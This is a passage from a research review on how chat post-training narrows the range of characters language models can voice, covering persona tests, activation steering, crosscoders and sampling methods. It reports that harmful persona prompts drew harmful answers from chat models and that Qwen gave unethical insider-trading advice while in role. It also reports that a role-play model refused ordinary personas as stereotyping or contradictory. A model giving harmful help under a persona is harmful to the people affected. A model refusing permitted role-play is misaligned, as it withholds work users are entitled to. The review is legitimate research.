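Individually, most of the personas looked faithful. Xiao and colleagues measured fidelity as the rank correlation between the assigned level of a trait and the persona's score on it, and five of the eight models scored above 0.9. In those five, the personas with high and low levels of a trait were on average 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations apart. If real people's scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds on a trait are about 4 standard deviations apart, so the five models exaggerated the difference by a factor of two or three. The researchers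 note that psychologists call a difference of 2 "huge", but that benchmark is too strict here because it applies to groups such as men and women, while the persona groups were designed to differ on the trait itself.

A high fidelity score is also fairly easy to earn on this questionnaire, because the profile may state that a persona is highly extraverted before the model rates statements about how outgoing the persona is. Attributes less directly connected to the question had much less effect. On the moral dilemmas, political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variance in any model's answers, and Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. There were no human answers for comparison, and liberals and conservatives may well agree about many private quarrels. But the contrast suggests that a chat model told to play an evasive councillor will make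 her evasive, while her age, class and politics may hardly affect what she thinks of a neighbour's behaviour.

The self-introductions also left out much of the profile. On average, 89 per cent mentioned the persona's gender and 86 per cent the country, but only 30 per cent mentioned age and 23 per cent social class. These figures come from a keyword search, which would have missed a persona who implied her class by describing her neighbourhood.

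### Models trained for role-play

Four of the eight models had extra training for role-play, but this did not make them better at voicing many kinds of character on the questionnaire. Llama 3.1 8B had a fidelity of 0.92, while CoSER-Llama-8B, a version trained further on data about literary characters, had 0.80. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle answer 84 per cent of the time, and its coverage was 0.16, compared with 0.47 for the original. Qwen3-32B had a fidelity of 0.94, and two role-play models built on it had 0.92 and 0.93, both with lower coverage than the original. The fourth role-play model, MiniMax-M2-Her, had a fidelity of only 0.41.

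A questionnaire may be an unfair test of these models, because playing a character in a scene takes different skills from rating statements about oneself. The prompt also introduced the model as "a helpful assistant acting out a specific persona", which may have made some of them answer more like the assistant. Still, skill at playing a character from a novel evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can represent a thousand ordinary people.

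The role-play model HER-32B also clearly refused some personas. It sometimes declined to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping. It also rejected the persona of an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness as contradictory. The lack of education is a reasonable objection, but many accountants are anxious or disagreeable.

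Xiao and colleagues did not test base models, reasoning that base models cannot reliably follow an instruction to play a persona. Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided this problem in their survey study by having base models continue an interview, and the same approach might work for a personality questionnaire.

### Advice that comforts or challenges

Other people's manner can be harder to reproduce than their opinions. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, using replies to 1,280 personal situations posted on Reddit, from 14 contexts such as relationships, debt and depression. They sorted advice into five approaches: constructive comfort, constructive challenge, the unhelpful counterparts of each (enabling and sneering), and neutral practical help.

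The main automated judge classed 46 per cent of the top-rated human replies as constructive comfort, compared with 91 to almost 100 per cent of replies by GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. With two other judges, the models' shares were 55 to 92 per cent and the human share was about 14 per cent. The models were more uniform than people by all three judges' figures, but how uniform they were varied a good deal between judges. The prompts did not ask for any particular approach, so these results show the models' default behaviour.

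For Olmo 3 7B, Kumar and colleagues could include the base model. Constructive comfort made up 27 per cent of the base model's replies, rising to 70 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 78 per cent after DPO, then falling to 74 per cent in the final Instruct model. As with the variety scores for the same family, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning. The base model's greater variety was not a sign of better judgement, since at every stage the model's approach matched that of the human reply only slightly more often than chance would predict.

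Kumar and colleagues then tested whether the Instruct model could challenge people when told to. Without guidance, at least one of six attempts was a constructive challenge in only 8 per cent of the situations that called for one. On 77 situations, they added either a label for the human adviser's approach or a reconstruction of the adviser's reasons. The success rate roughly tripled, to 22 or 23 per cent, so the model was steerable to some extent, but it still usually failed in all six attempts. It is unclear whether the base model would have done better, because the researchers did not give it the same guidance. The classification is also rough, since the main judge and one of the researchers gave exactly the same score only 47 per cent of the time on the scale that separates constructive challenge from sneering.

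### Why lost recognition is a problem for the suppression view

Many requests for other voices succeed, although the strong replacement view predicts that they should generally fail. GPT-4.1 mini could take either side of most value questions after OpenAI's full post-training, and most of the models that Xiao and colleagues tested gave personas their assigned traits. Even after one-sided training, Llama's written answers leaned towards whichever side the prompt requested. These results are hard to reconcile with a network that has lost every other viewpoint. They are weaker evidence about manner, because a judge who rates only an essay's position would give full marks to a collectivist argument in the assistant's usual style.

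The suppression view can explain reduced steerability, because the instruction may be too weak. Lost recognition is harder for it to explain. A model asked which of two actions is collectivist can answer as the assistant, without speaking as a collectivist. If training had only made the model less likely to speak as a collectivist, it should still be able to recognize the collectivist action.

Llama may have lost the ability to tell the two sides apart, or it may have acquired a habit of choosing one option whatever the question. Either way, training had changed more than the probability of each speaker, which counts against the pure form of the suppression view. But the network probably still contained the distinction between the sides, because a little further training on recognition questions restored both recognition and steerability to more than 90 per cent. Learning the distinction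 from nothing would probably have taken much longer.

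## What the network's internal activity shows about other characters

A chat model that writes a councillor badly may still distinguish her internally from the teacher and the teenager. Researchers check this by examining the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while turning text into next-token probabilities. A large model computes thousands of them for each token at each layer, so its state at one token and one layer is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

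Many properties of text correspond to *directions* in this space. If the activations for rude replies lie, on average, to one side of those for polite replies, the arrow from the polite average to the rude one is a direction for rudeness. Researchers can measure how far along the arrow an activation lies. They can also *steer* the network by adding the arrow to its activations while it writes, then check whether the text becomes ruder. If it does, the direction affects what the network writes. Measurement alone shows only that the network detects rudeness.

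Other methods find directions without anyone choosing a property first. *Principal component analysis* finds the direction along which a set of points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary of directions. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as sarcasm.

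### Mapping 275 roles

Lu and colleagues used these ideas in *The Assistant Axis* to map the characters that three open chat models can play: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote a list of 275 roles, from editor and teenager to ghost and hive, and five instructions for playing each one. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. Pairing each instruction with each question gave 1,200 responses per role.

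Another language model then judged whether each response played the role fully, played it partially (while still identifying as an AI), or didn't play it. The researchers discarded the last group. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the remaining responses to get a *role vector*. They averaged full and partial role-play separately, so one role could produce two vectors, and they required at least ten responses for each vector. This left between 377 and 463 vectors per model. Finally, they collected 1,200 responses to the same questions with no role assigned and averaged their activations to locate the default assistant.

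The *Assistant Axis* is the arrow from the average role to the default assistant:

$$a = h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} v_r,$$

where $h_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation of the default assistant and $v_1,\dots,v_R$ are the vectors for full role-play. Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, with the teacher at (4, 1), the councillor at (3, 2), the teenager at (−1, 3) and the default assistant at (6, 2). The average role is (2, 2), so the axis is (4, 0). The teacher is closest to the assistant along this axis, and the teenager is furthest away. Subtracting half the axis from the assistant's activation gives (4, 2), which is near the teacher. Subtracting twice the axis gives (−2, 2), which is beyond all three characters.

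### Where the assistant lies among them

In all three models, the main component of the role vectors ran from characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The order of the roles along it was very similar across models, with a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. The default assistant was 0.03 of the full range from the consultants' end. On each of the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 of the range from the nearer end, so it was not extreme on any of them.

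The analysis used only role vectors, and Lu and colleagues located the default assistant afterwards, so the method did not build in the assistant's extreme position. But the set included vectors from partial role-play, in which the model still identified as an AI. Because there were only 275 roles, at least 102 of each model's vectors must be of this kind. The vectors were therefore bound to vary in how much of the assistant remained, which may help explain why that variation became the main component.

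A few components account for much of the difference between roles. Reaching 70 per cent took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Combinations of four numbers can describe any number of characters, so Gemma isn't limited to four. The count may be low because averaging over 240 questions removes the finer differences. The role components accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations over ordinary chat responses. Much of the rest probably concerns subject matter and grammar, but it could also include some of a character's particular views.

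### Steering away from the assistant

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Chat models tend to accept these roles while still calling themselves AI. The researchers told each model to play a role and asked it a question such as "Who are you?" while pushing its activations along the axis.

Pushing the networks' internal activity away from the assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. With a moderate push, it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama was the most likely to drop the assistant identity, and its new identities were about equally human and nonhuman. Gemma's were more often nonhuman.

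When pushed harder away from the assistant, the models often switched to a mystical, theatrical style, whatever role they had been given. Anthropic's summary of the research suggests that this style may be average role-playing at its extreme. That seems more likely than a hidden character emerging once the assistant is suppressed, because the axis points from the assistant towards the average of all the roles, including ghosts and bards. A strong push therefore adds what those roles have in common and nothing specific to a single role, such as an economist.

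The moderate pushes are better evidence that other characters survive, because the models gave answers that suited the requested role. But the questions were about identity, and claiming a birthplace is an easy part of playing an economist. The test did not measure whether the model reasoned or wrote like one.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models to one region of this space but "only loosely tethers them to it". Prompts alone can move them a long way. Models told to adopt a harmful persona gave harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same kinds of question without the persona. In simulated conversations, requests to write in a specific author's voice were among the messages that moved activations away from the assistant. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position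 of the next response.

Models also return easily to the assistant character. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who arranges insider trading and readily gave unethical advice. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, its activations moved back to the assistant's range, and it then refused a request about fake passports in half of the repeated runs. Asking the simulated councillor for help with a spreadsheet might bring the assistant back in the same way.

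These results count against the strong replacement view. They fit the suppression view, but also the weak replacement view, because a character can be far from the assistant along one axis and still share some of its preferences. None of the three models was among the most capable when the research appeared, and none used reasoning in these tests, so other characters may stay closer to the assistant in models with more post-training.

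### The comparison with base models

If the axis exists before post-training, the assistant is partly made from characters that the base model already had. The researchers took the axis from chat models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they continued openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant's end, the base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. The axis therefore had a related meaning in the base models, before any assistant training.

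According to Anthropic's summary, the axes of base and chat models look very similar. In the detailed comparison behind this, which used Gemma, researchers recorded the base model's activations as it read the responses that the chat model had written in each role. The first three components of the two models had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The vectors for individual roles had similarities above 0.99.

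The figure of 0.99 may be weak evidence about characters. If Lu and colleagues computed it before subtracting what all the roles share, a large shared part could produce it alone. Suppose each vector has a part of length 10 that all roles share and a part of length 1 that is specific to the role. Even if the specific parts in the two models were unrelated, the similarity would be 100/101, or about 0.99. The similarities between components are more informative because the researchers subtracted the average role before computing them.

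A more important limitation is that the base model read text written by the chat model, so the experiment covers only characters that the chat model could already perform, in the way it performs them. If post-training had made every teenager more polite, the base model would have read only polite teenagers. The result shows that the two models represent the same text in similar ways, but not that they can produce the same characters. To detect a character that only the base model can write, the chat model would have to read text by the base model or by real people.

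### Trait directions from before post-training

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) let a base model write its own text, using checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. The model continued prompts that described someone called Alex, who had the trait or its opposite, in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. They took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of continuation as the direction for the trait.

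Usable directions for character traits appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training. Directions from the base model still moved neutral answers towards the trait after the model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. If post-training had erased these traits and rebuilt them elsewhere, the old directions should have had no effect.

Their effect varied by training stage. Supervised fine-tuning weakened it only for impoliteness, DPO weakened it for evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning changed it little. Yet Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than DPO did in the same model family. The loss of variety and the suppression of particular traits therefore don't follow the same course through training, as the variety view would lead one to expect.

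The study also found that how often a checkpoint expressed a trait when the prompt described it had little to do with how well the trait's direction steered the model. Directions from checkpoints that seldom expressed the trait could steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints. In a second model, Apertus 8B, the humour direction steered the model fairly well even though prompts rarely produced humour. A model can therefore have a usable representation of a trait that prompts usually fail to bring out.

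Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that four traits fall far short of a full range of characters. A harsh councillor, for example, combines rudeness with a record in office, loyalties and a way of arguing. The directions for each could remain intact while the combination became harder to produce. The effects of steering were also modest. It raised the average evil score by 10 to 13 points out of 100 in a comparison of several ways of extracting the evil direction from a base model. In Apertus, evil directions extracted during most of pre-training had almost no effect on the chat version.

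### How many features carry over

Sparse autoencoders allow a broader search because researchers don't have to choose the traits in advance. Marks and colleagues cite several findings that autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its chat version, and take this as a sign that post-training mostly keeps the base model's concepts. They also note that features which respond to sarcastic or secretive people in ordinary text make the assistant sarcastic or secretive when researchers activate them artificially. But an autoencoder trained only on the base model has no features for anything post-training added, so researchers would look for that in the chat model activity it fails to reconstruct.

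A *crosscoder* avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models, in which each entry has a separate direction for each model. If an entry's direction in the base model has a length close to zero, the entry is useful only for the chat model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They compared the original training method with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active entries and does not penalise the length of the directions.

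| Entries out of 73,728 | Original method | BatchTopK |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chat model only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base model only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The original method greatly exaggerated the difference between the models. A further check showed that about two-thirds of its supposedly chat-only entries were also in the base model. With BatchTopK, only 0.18 per cent of the dictionary was exclusive to the chat model, 85 per cent was shared, and the rest fitted none of the three categories. The new entries mostly concerned how to handle a request. Some responded to harmful questions, others to false claims by the user or to the requested answer length. Forty per cent of the new entries were active mainly on the chat template's markers.

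If post-training had deleted characters, their features should be among the dictionary entries for the base model only, and there are just five of those. That fits the suppression view, but a count of entries is a poor measure of how much has changed. Minder and colleagues used the whole dictionary to make the base model's activations resemble the chat model's. This reduced the gap between the two models' next-word predictions by 59 per cent over full responses. Using what the dictionary had failed to capture instead reduced the gap by slightly more, so a good deal of the chat model's behaviour lies outside the counted features.

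Crosscoders may also find shared features more easily, because an entry that helps to rebuild both models' activations improves the overall reconstruction more than one that helps with only one model's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore changes the design to better find features exclusive to one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several designs on ten models, each with a narrow, known change from fine-tuning. Its own method, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences, found the relevant feature in all ten. BatchTopK found it in five with one setting and four with another. Full post-training changes a model much more than these narrow cases do, so the miss rate may not carry over, but a small count of exclusive features does not prove that little else changed.

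Minder and colleagues also cannot tell a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations, and a better count would not solve this. Among the entries from the original method, they found 109 pairs, one entry from each model, with almost the same direction. In most pairs, the two entries were active mainly in different contexts. The same could happen to a character's features. A feature for teenage slang might remain unchanged and count as shared, but respond in the chat model only to a teenager's messages and never when the model itself is writing.

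### From a representation to a voice

A person can recognise a Glaswegian accent without being able to imitate it. The gap between recognising and imitating should be narrower in a language model, because it uses the same weights to read and write, and predicts the next token in both cases. But the gap can still be wide. The chat version of Olmo 3 32B estimated Republican opinion well but voiced it badly. Llama showed the reverse after one-sided training, when it could still argue for a side that it scored badly at recognising.

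Steering provides some evidence that the network can still produce other characters, because a direction that makes a model write rudely does more than record that the model has read something rude. However, steering shows what the network can do when researchers alter its activations, and users can change only the prompt. A character that appears only under steering still exists in the network, as the suppression view claims, but it is lost for most practical purposes.

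Even a convincing voice would not show that the network contains a separate character. Lu and colleagues' role vectors come from responses to instructions such as "You are a programmer", so part of each vector may represent the task of playing someone. An assistant imitating a teenager would also need to represent the teenager, and its activations would differ from those of an assistant imitating a councillor. Role vectors would therefore differ whether the network contained separate characters or only an assistant imitating them. It is also unclear how separate any two characters are in a network that builds them from the same features. *Story Imprinting* interprets earlier research as showing that human characters and the assistant have overlapping representations.

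Researchers could look for the assistant inside the other roles by comparing a chat model's activations when it writes as a teenager with its activations when it reads posts by real teenagers, and doing the same for the teacher and the councillor. If writing added the same component in all three roles, and removing it made the letters less mild and balanced, this would suggest an assistant behind all three. The base model should not show the same component when it writes.

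### What a matched comparison would need

To measure character range before and after training, researchers would need to have a base model, its chat version and the checkpoints in between write as the same several hundred characters. The prompts should be openings written by real people, given to every model as plain text, because instructions would put the base model at a disadvantage. Researchers could also give the chat versions the openings and role instructions in their usual template to see how much the format matters.

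The test should cover both reading and writing. Every model would read the same letters by real people, and a simple classifier would predict each writer's role from the model's activations, using letters that the classifier had not been trained on. Each model would also write letters in different roles, and human readers would try to identify the role without knowing which model wrote them. All the letters would have to be about the same subject.

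Suppose the classifier distinguishes the teacher, the councillor and the teenager 90 per cent of the time in the base model and 88 per cent in the chat model, while readers identify the character in 80 per cent of the base model's letters and only 45 per cent of the chat model's. Chance is 33 per cent. The chat model would then have kept the distinctions but lost much of its ability to express them in writing. If the classifier's score also fell to 45 per cent, the chat model would probably have lost the distinctions themselves, though a more powerful classifier might still find them in another form.

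The last step would be to add the base model's direction for each role to the chat model's activations. If the letters regained the base model's harshness, slang and mistakes, and not just the right job title, the chat model would have kept the ability to produce those voices.

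## Recovering character range without retraining the model

If a voice comes back while the weights stay the same, post-training cannot have erased it. A method that changes only the prompt or the sampling can therefore provide evidence for the suppression view, as long as the voice comes from the chat model's own weights. But a prompt that contains ten of the teacher's letters already supplies much of her voice, and a method that takes words from a base model may show only that the base model still has the range. Failures are weaker evidence than successes, because a better prompt might have worked.

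Steering along the Assistant Axis also doesn't change the weights, and it made chat models more likely to take on other identities. But most users can't steer a model this way, because they can change only the prompt and a few sampling settings.

### Four tests of recovery

Most studies of recovery report a variety score. A method that restores character range should do more than raise that score, and four tests would show whether it does:

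- *Distinctness*: answers differ more between characters than between repeated attempts at one character.
- *Fidelity*: each character has the views and manner of the person or group it represents.
- *Proportion*: views and characters turn up as often as they do in the population.
- *Comparison with the base model*: on the other three tests, the method brings the chat model close to its own base model. Without this comparison, nobody can tell what post-training removed from what the network never had.

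Suppose ten residents have written to a newspaper about closing the library. One strongly favours closure, two favour it, three oppose it and four strongly oppose it. Researchers describe the residents to a chat model, without giving their opinions, and ask it to write a letter as each one. Ten separate requests produce ten letters that oppose closure. One request for ten letters "as varied as possible" produces three strongly in favour, two in favour, two against and three strongly against. A third attempt produces a list in which the share of each opinion matches that of the real letters. In both lists, the model assigns the opinions to residents at random. The researchers also delete the opinions from the letters and ask readers to match each letter to its writer. The table gives invented but plausible results.

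| Source of the letters | Different opinions | TVD from residents | Residents with their own opinion (of 10) | Writers that readers identify (of 10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten separate requests | 1 | 0.7 | 3 | 2 |
| One varied list | 4 | 0.2 | 2.5 on average | 2 |
| List with the right shares | 4 | 0 | 3 on average | 2 |
| Base model | 4 | 0.1 | 5 | 6 |

The opinions in the varied list have a higher entropy than the residents' own (1.97 bits against 1.85). But the list contains three times as many strong supporters of closure as it should, and it gives the correct opinion to slightly fewer residents than ten identical letters do. Correcting the shares fixes the proportions but hardly improves fidelity. The letters also remain hard to tell apart, although the base model's letters show that the network could once write more distinct ones. The base model gets only half of the opinions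 right, so not every error should be blamed on post-training.

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) makes the same point about simulated surveys, that matching the overall shares does not show that the simulated respondents are faithful. When a question allows several answers, researchers also have to check how many options each respondent ticks and which ones go together. Collapse can leave some options that no simulated respondent picks.

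### Temperature and chat formatting

Raising the temperature is the easiest method to try, but it mostly adds noise to the choice of individual words. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, a higher temperature lowered a chat model's accuracy on school mathematics without adding meaningful diversity. On open-ended prompts, the chat model scored well for variety of wording at high temperatures, but mainly because it wrote long, poor answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues had no more success with a temperature of 1.5 for their simulated respondents.

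Removing the chat template recovers more variety. Yun and colleagues compared prompts with and without it on five post-trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and nine tasks, including commonsense questions, stories and recommendations. Variety was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of story openings, Llama 3 8B's semantic diversity doubled, from 0.19 to 0.38. When they asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the prompt with the template produced mostly science stories, while the prompt without it also produced sport, health and politics. Raising the temperature had less effect with the template than without it.

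The special markers are only part of the cause. Replacing them with meaningless ones helped a little, but with plain-text labels for the user and the assistant, output was still much less varied than with the bare instruction. A prompt that looks like a conversation seems to be enough to bring out the assistant's habits. Encouraging the model to be creative while keeping the template did not reliably increase variety. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it raised the diversity of stories on one set of prompts only from 0.33 to 0.34, whereas removing the template raised it to 0.48. It increased the entropy of travel recommendations from 2.1 to 3.5 but lowered that of book recommendations from 2.2 to 1.0.

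Yun and colleagues' main results include no diversity scores for base models, but they did compare a base model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a version they had fine-tuned on chat-formatted instructions, using six ability tests. The fine-tuned version solved 39 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems with the template and 24 per cent without it, while the base model solved 26 per cent. On IFEval, the fine-tuned version met 31 per cent of the formatting instructions with the template and 16 per cent without it, while the base model met 18 per cent. Removing the template moved the fine-tuned version's score closer to the base model's on all six tests, though only very slightly on one.

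The suppression view would predict this, since some of what the model learned in fine-tuning seems to switch off when the format changes. But a model that no longer follows instructions will not write as the councillor when asked. Peeperkorn and colleagues' plain-text stories and Sorensen and colleagues' prediction tests also showed that the recovery is only partial in other models. Karouzos and colleagues reported that suppressing Olmo 3's written reasoning, another change of format, restored no diversity.

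### Examples and life stories in the prompt

A prompt can also supply evidence about the speaker, such as earlier answers or a long account of the person's life. To judge whether this restores that person's voice, researchers have to test the model on something the prompt does not contain. Sorensen and colleagues did this with a survey task, and the chat models still did worse than their base models.

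Giving models backstories has had some success, but not as a way to restore character range in chat models. Grief-Albert and colleagues include Moon and colleagues' (2024) work on backstories among the studies that found promising agreement with surveys. They also note that Moon and colleagues chose base models because post-training skews a model's opinions.

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) based simulated people on 2,414 real respondents to the World Values Survey and ran each one separately, but the pooled answers still clustered on a single option. In a travel-booking task with one model, the simulated people chose the cheapest option about 80 per cent of the time. The share choosing comfort rose with income, from 0 per cent in the low-income group to 7 per cent in the middle and 32 per cent in the high-income group. The persona therefore affected the choice, but usually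 not enough to overcome the model's default.

Averages can hide such failures. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models against a 2010 experiment in which Koreans bought instant noodles under 12 kinds of promotion. The data were unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have seen the results in training. The models reproduced fairly well how preferences changed between promotions, but failed to reproduce the variation in how many packets people bought, especially the unusually large purchases.

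### Why raters may favour typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a way to recover variety that follows from their explanation of how models lose it. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters reward typical answers even when others are equally good, the reward model learns to do so too. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's log-probability as a measure of typicality and, apart from a noise term, write the reward as

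$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $u(x,y)$ is the answer's real merit and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With the bias, training raises the relative odds of two equally good answers to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, whereas those odds would otherwise stay the same. If the base model gives two equally good letters probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent and the exponent is 5, the trained model gives them 88 and 12 per cent.

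Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters in the HelpSteer dataset had scored as equally correct. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, the odds that raters found it more helpful rose by 42 to 47 per cent. In four other preference datasets, one of them rated by GPT-4, the preferred answer was the more typical one about 54 to 62 per cent of the time. The bias toward typical answers looks real, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and a base model may assign clear text a higher probability.

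The amount of narrowing the bias causes is less certain. The estimated $\alpha$ of about 0.6 applies to the average log-probability per token, whereas the exponent in the formula applies to the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, $\alpha$ falls to about 0.006. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is then 1.06, and the probabilities of the two letters change from 60 and 40 per cent to 61 and 39. The bias strongly favours one of two equally good answers only when the penalty is much weaker. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the exponent is about 7 and the split is roughly 94 to 6.

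Zhang and colleagues' own results also show that most of the loss came before preference training. They measured the diversity of poems by Tulu 3 70B and its base model, Llama 3.1 70B. With an ordinary request, the score fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training with DPO. The last step accounted for about 29 per cent of the fall, close to its share in the Olmo 3 Instruct line.

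### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

The remedy, *verbalized sampling*, is a prompt that asks for several answers and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee. If a collapsed model gives only its likeliest reply to any prompt, it always returns the same joke when asked for one, but when asked for five it returns five jokes, even if the list is always the same. A program can then pick among them according to the stated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a reply can match the base model's distribution in principle. In practice, the match depends on how well the model estimates the probabilities.

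In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of an ordinary request, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. Human raters also saw more variety. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they scored pairs of jokes at 1.83 with an ordinary request and 3.01 with the method. Asking only for a list already raised the score for jokes to 2.93, so adding probabilities made little difference. Probabilities helped more with stories, which scored 2.74 with an ordinary request, 2.76 with a list and 3.06 with probabilities.

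In the Tulu experiment, verbalized sampling kept the diversity of poems after DPO at about 30 per cent, two-thirds of the base model's level. This recovered somewhat more than half of the diversity lost with an ordinary request. Springer and colleagues had Qwen and Llama chat models brainstorm ideas first or write several stories in one reply. They also found more variety, but not as much as in the base models.

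Later studies disagree about how much the probabilities contribute. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with an existing prompt that simply asks for all the answers. On simple questions with many answers, the plain prompt covered 92 per cent of the answers with Llama 8B and 93 per cent with GPT-4o after up to 100 attempts. Verbalized sampling covered 89 and 78 per cent. When the request for probabilities was in the user's prompt instead of the system prompt, verbalized sampling no longer trailed with Llama and trailed by less with GPT-4o.

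The method has worked better for estimating proportions. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* used it to correct the too-narrow spread of survey answers in three families of models. *CogGym* (2026) tested a more recent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on experiments that people had also taken. On text questions, the median divergence from the human answers was 0.11 when the model stated a distribution and 0.29 when researchers ran it ten times and pooled the answers. Some of that gap is due to chance because ten answers are a small sample, but stating the distribution gave the lower divergence in 91 per cent of the text experiments.

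Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing characters. They simulated conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to a charity. The model played the person being persuaded, using a real participant's persona. At each turn it wrote several possible replies, and a program picked one. The spread of donations moved closer to the human one, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the real conversations. The simulated people also resisted persuasion and changed their minds. However, their language was still more complex than the real participants', which suggests that the method restored their decisions better than their way of speaking.

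### Knowing about voices and speaking in them

A chat model can write a varied list while still speaking as the assistant. When it writes ten letters in one reply, it has the earlier letters in its context and can deliberately make each new one different. An assistant with knowledge of the sorts of people who live in a town could write all ten letters and remain the speaker throughout. When a base model writes ten letters separately, it writes each one without the others in context, and the variety comes from uncertainty about who is writing.

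Zhang and colleagues got one of their best results when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name American states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of pre-training text. Naming states involves no character, so the model must have relied only on what it had learned about those frequencies.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) separates the two abilities more clearly. On nine tasks, general-purpose models usually came closer to human behaviour when they stated a distribution than when researchers pooled their simulations of individuals. Models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do the opposite. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating individuals and last at stating distributions. A model's accuracy in describing a population is therefore poor evidence that it can simulate the people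 in it.

The distinction matters less for the donation conversations, where the voice had to last for several turns. Researchers could test lists in a similar way by starting a new conversation with the first paragraph of the teenager's letter from a list and having the model continue for several pages. If the text drifted into balanced, courteous prose while the base model's continuation stayed in character, the list would have contained little more than a sketch of the teenager.

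### Writing with a base model and a chat model together

Joint sampling takes the missing variety directly from the base model. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* describes BACo, a program that switches between a base model and its chat version within a single answer. Under its best rule, the base model writes the next word when its likeliest token has a probability below a set threshold, a sign that several continuations are plausible. The chat model writes the rest, including punctuation and formatting. After "The council should", many verbs are possible, so the base model would probably write the next word. After "as a matter of", the base model gives "fact" a probability close to 1, so the chat model would write the next word. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text.

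When the base version of Llama 3 8B answered an open-ended prompt ten times, its answers fell into an average of 8.1 groups by meaning, and a reward model scored their quality at 1.3. The chat version's answers fell into 2.6 groups and scored 7.6. Four expert annotators judged the answers the two models produced jointly with BACo more diverse than the chat model's on 79 per cent of prompts from one set and 64 per cent from another, though the annotators agreed only moderately. They also rated the joint answers higher for quality (4.04 against 2.83 out of 5 on the first set). Letting the models switch at random increased variety of wording but added little variety of meaning.

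The base model supplies much of the variety in BACo, so good results do not show that the chat model kept its range. When the researchers paired two chat models under the same rule, they gained almost nothing. The measures compare meaning, wording and plot, but do not test whether readers can tell one character from another. The base model also contributes most at the start of an answer and less as it goes on, so a letter might open in the teenager's voice and end in the assistant's.

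When the threshold was set high to get more variety, one of the models sometimes ended its answer too early, and the program had to start again. The method also needs the matching base model, which is a larger obstacle because developers have not released one for most of the leading chat models.

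## Recovering character range by further training

Further training can change a chat model much more than a prompt can, but its successes are harder to interpret. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on letters by teenagers, and the model then writes convincingly as a teenager. The training may have brought back an ability the model still had, or it may have taught the model that ability anew. The same uncertainty applies to Olmo 3's Instruct line, which regained part of its lost variety after a second round of fine-tuning on answers from more sources.

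### Telling release from relearning

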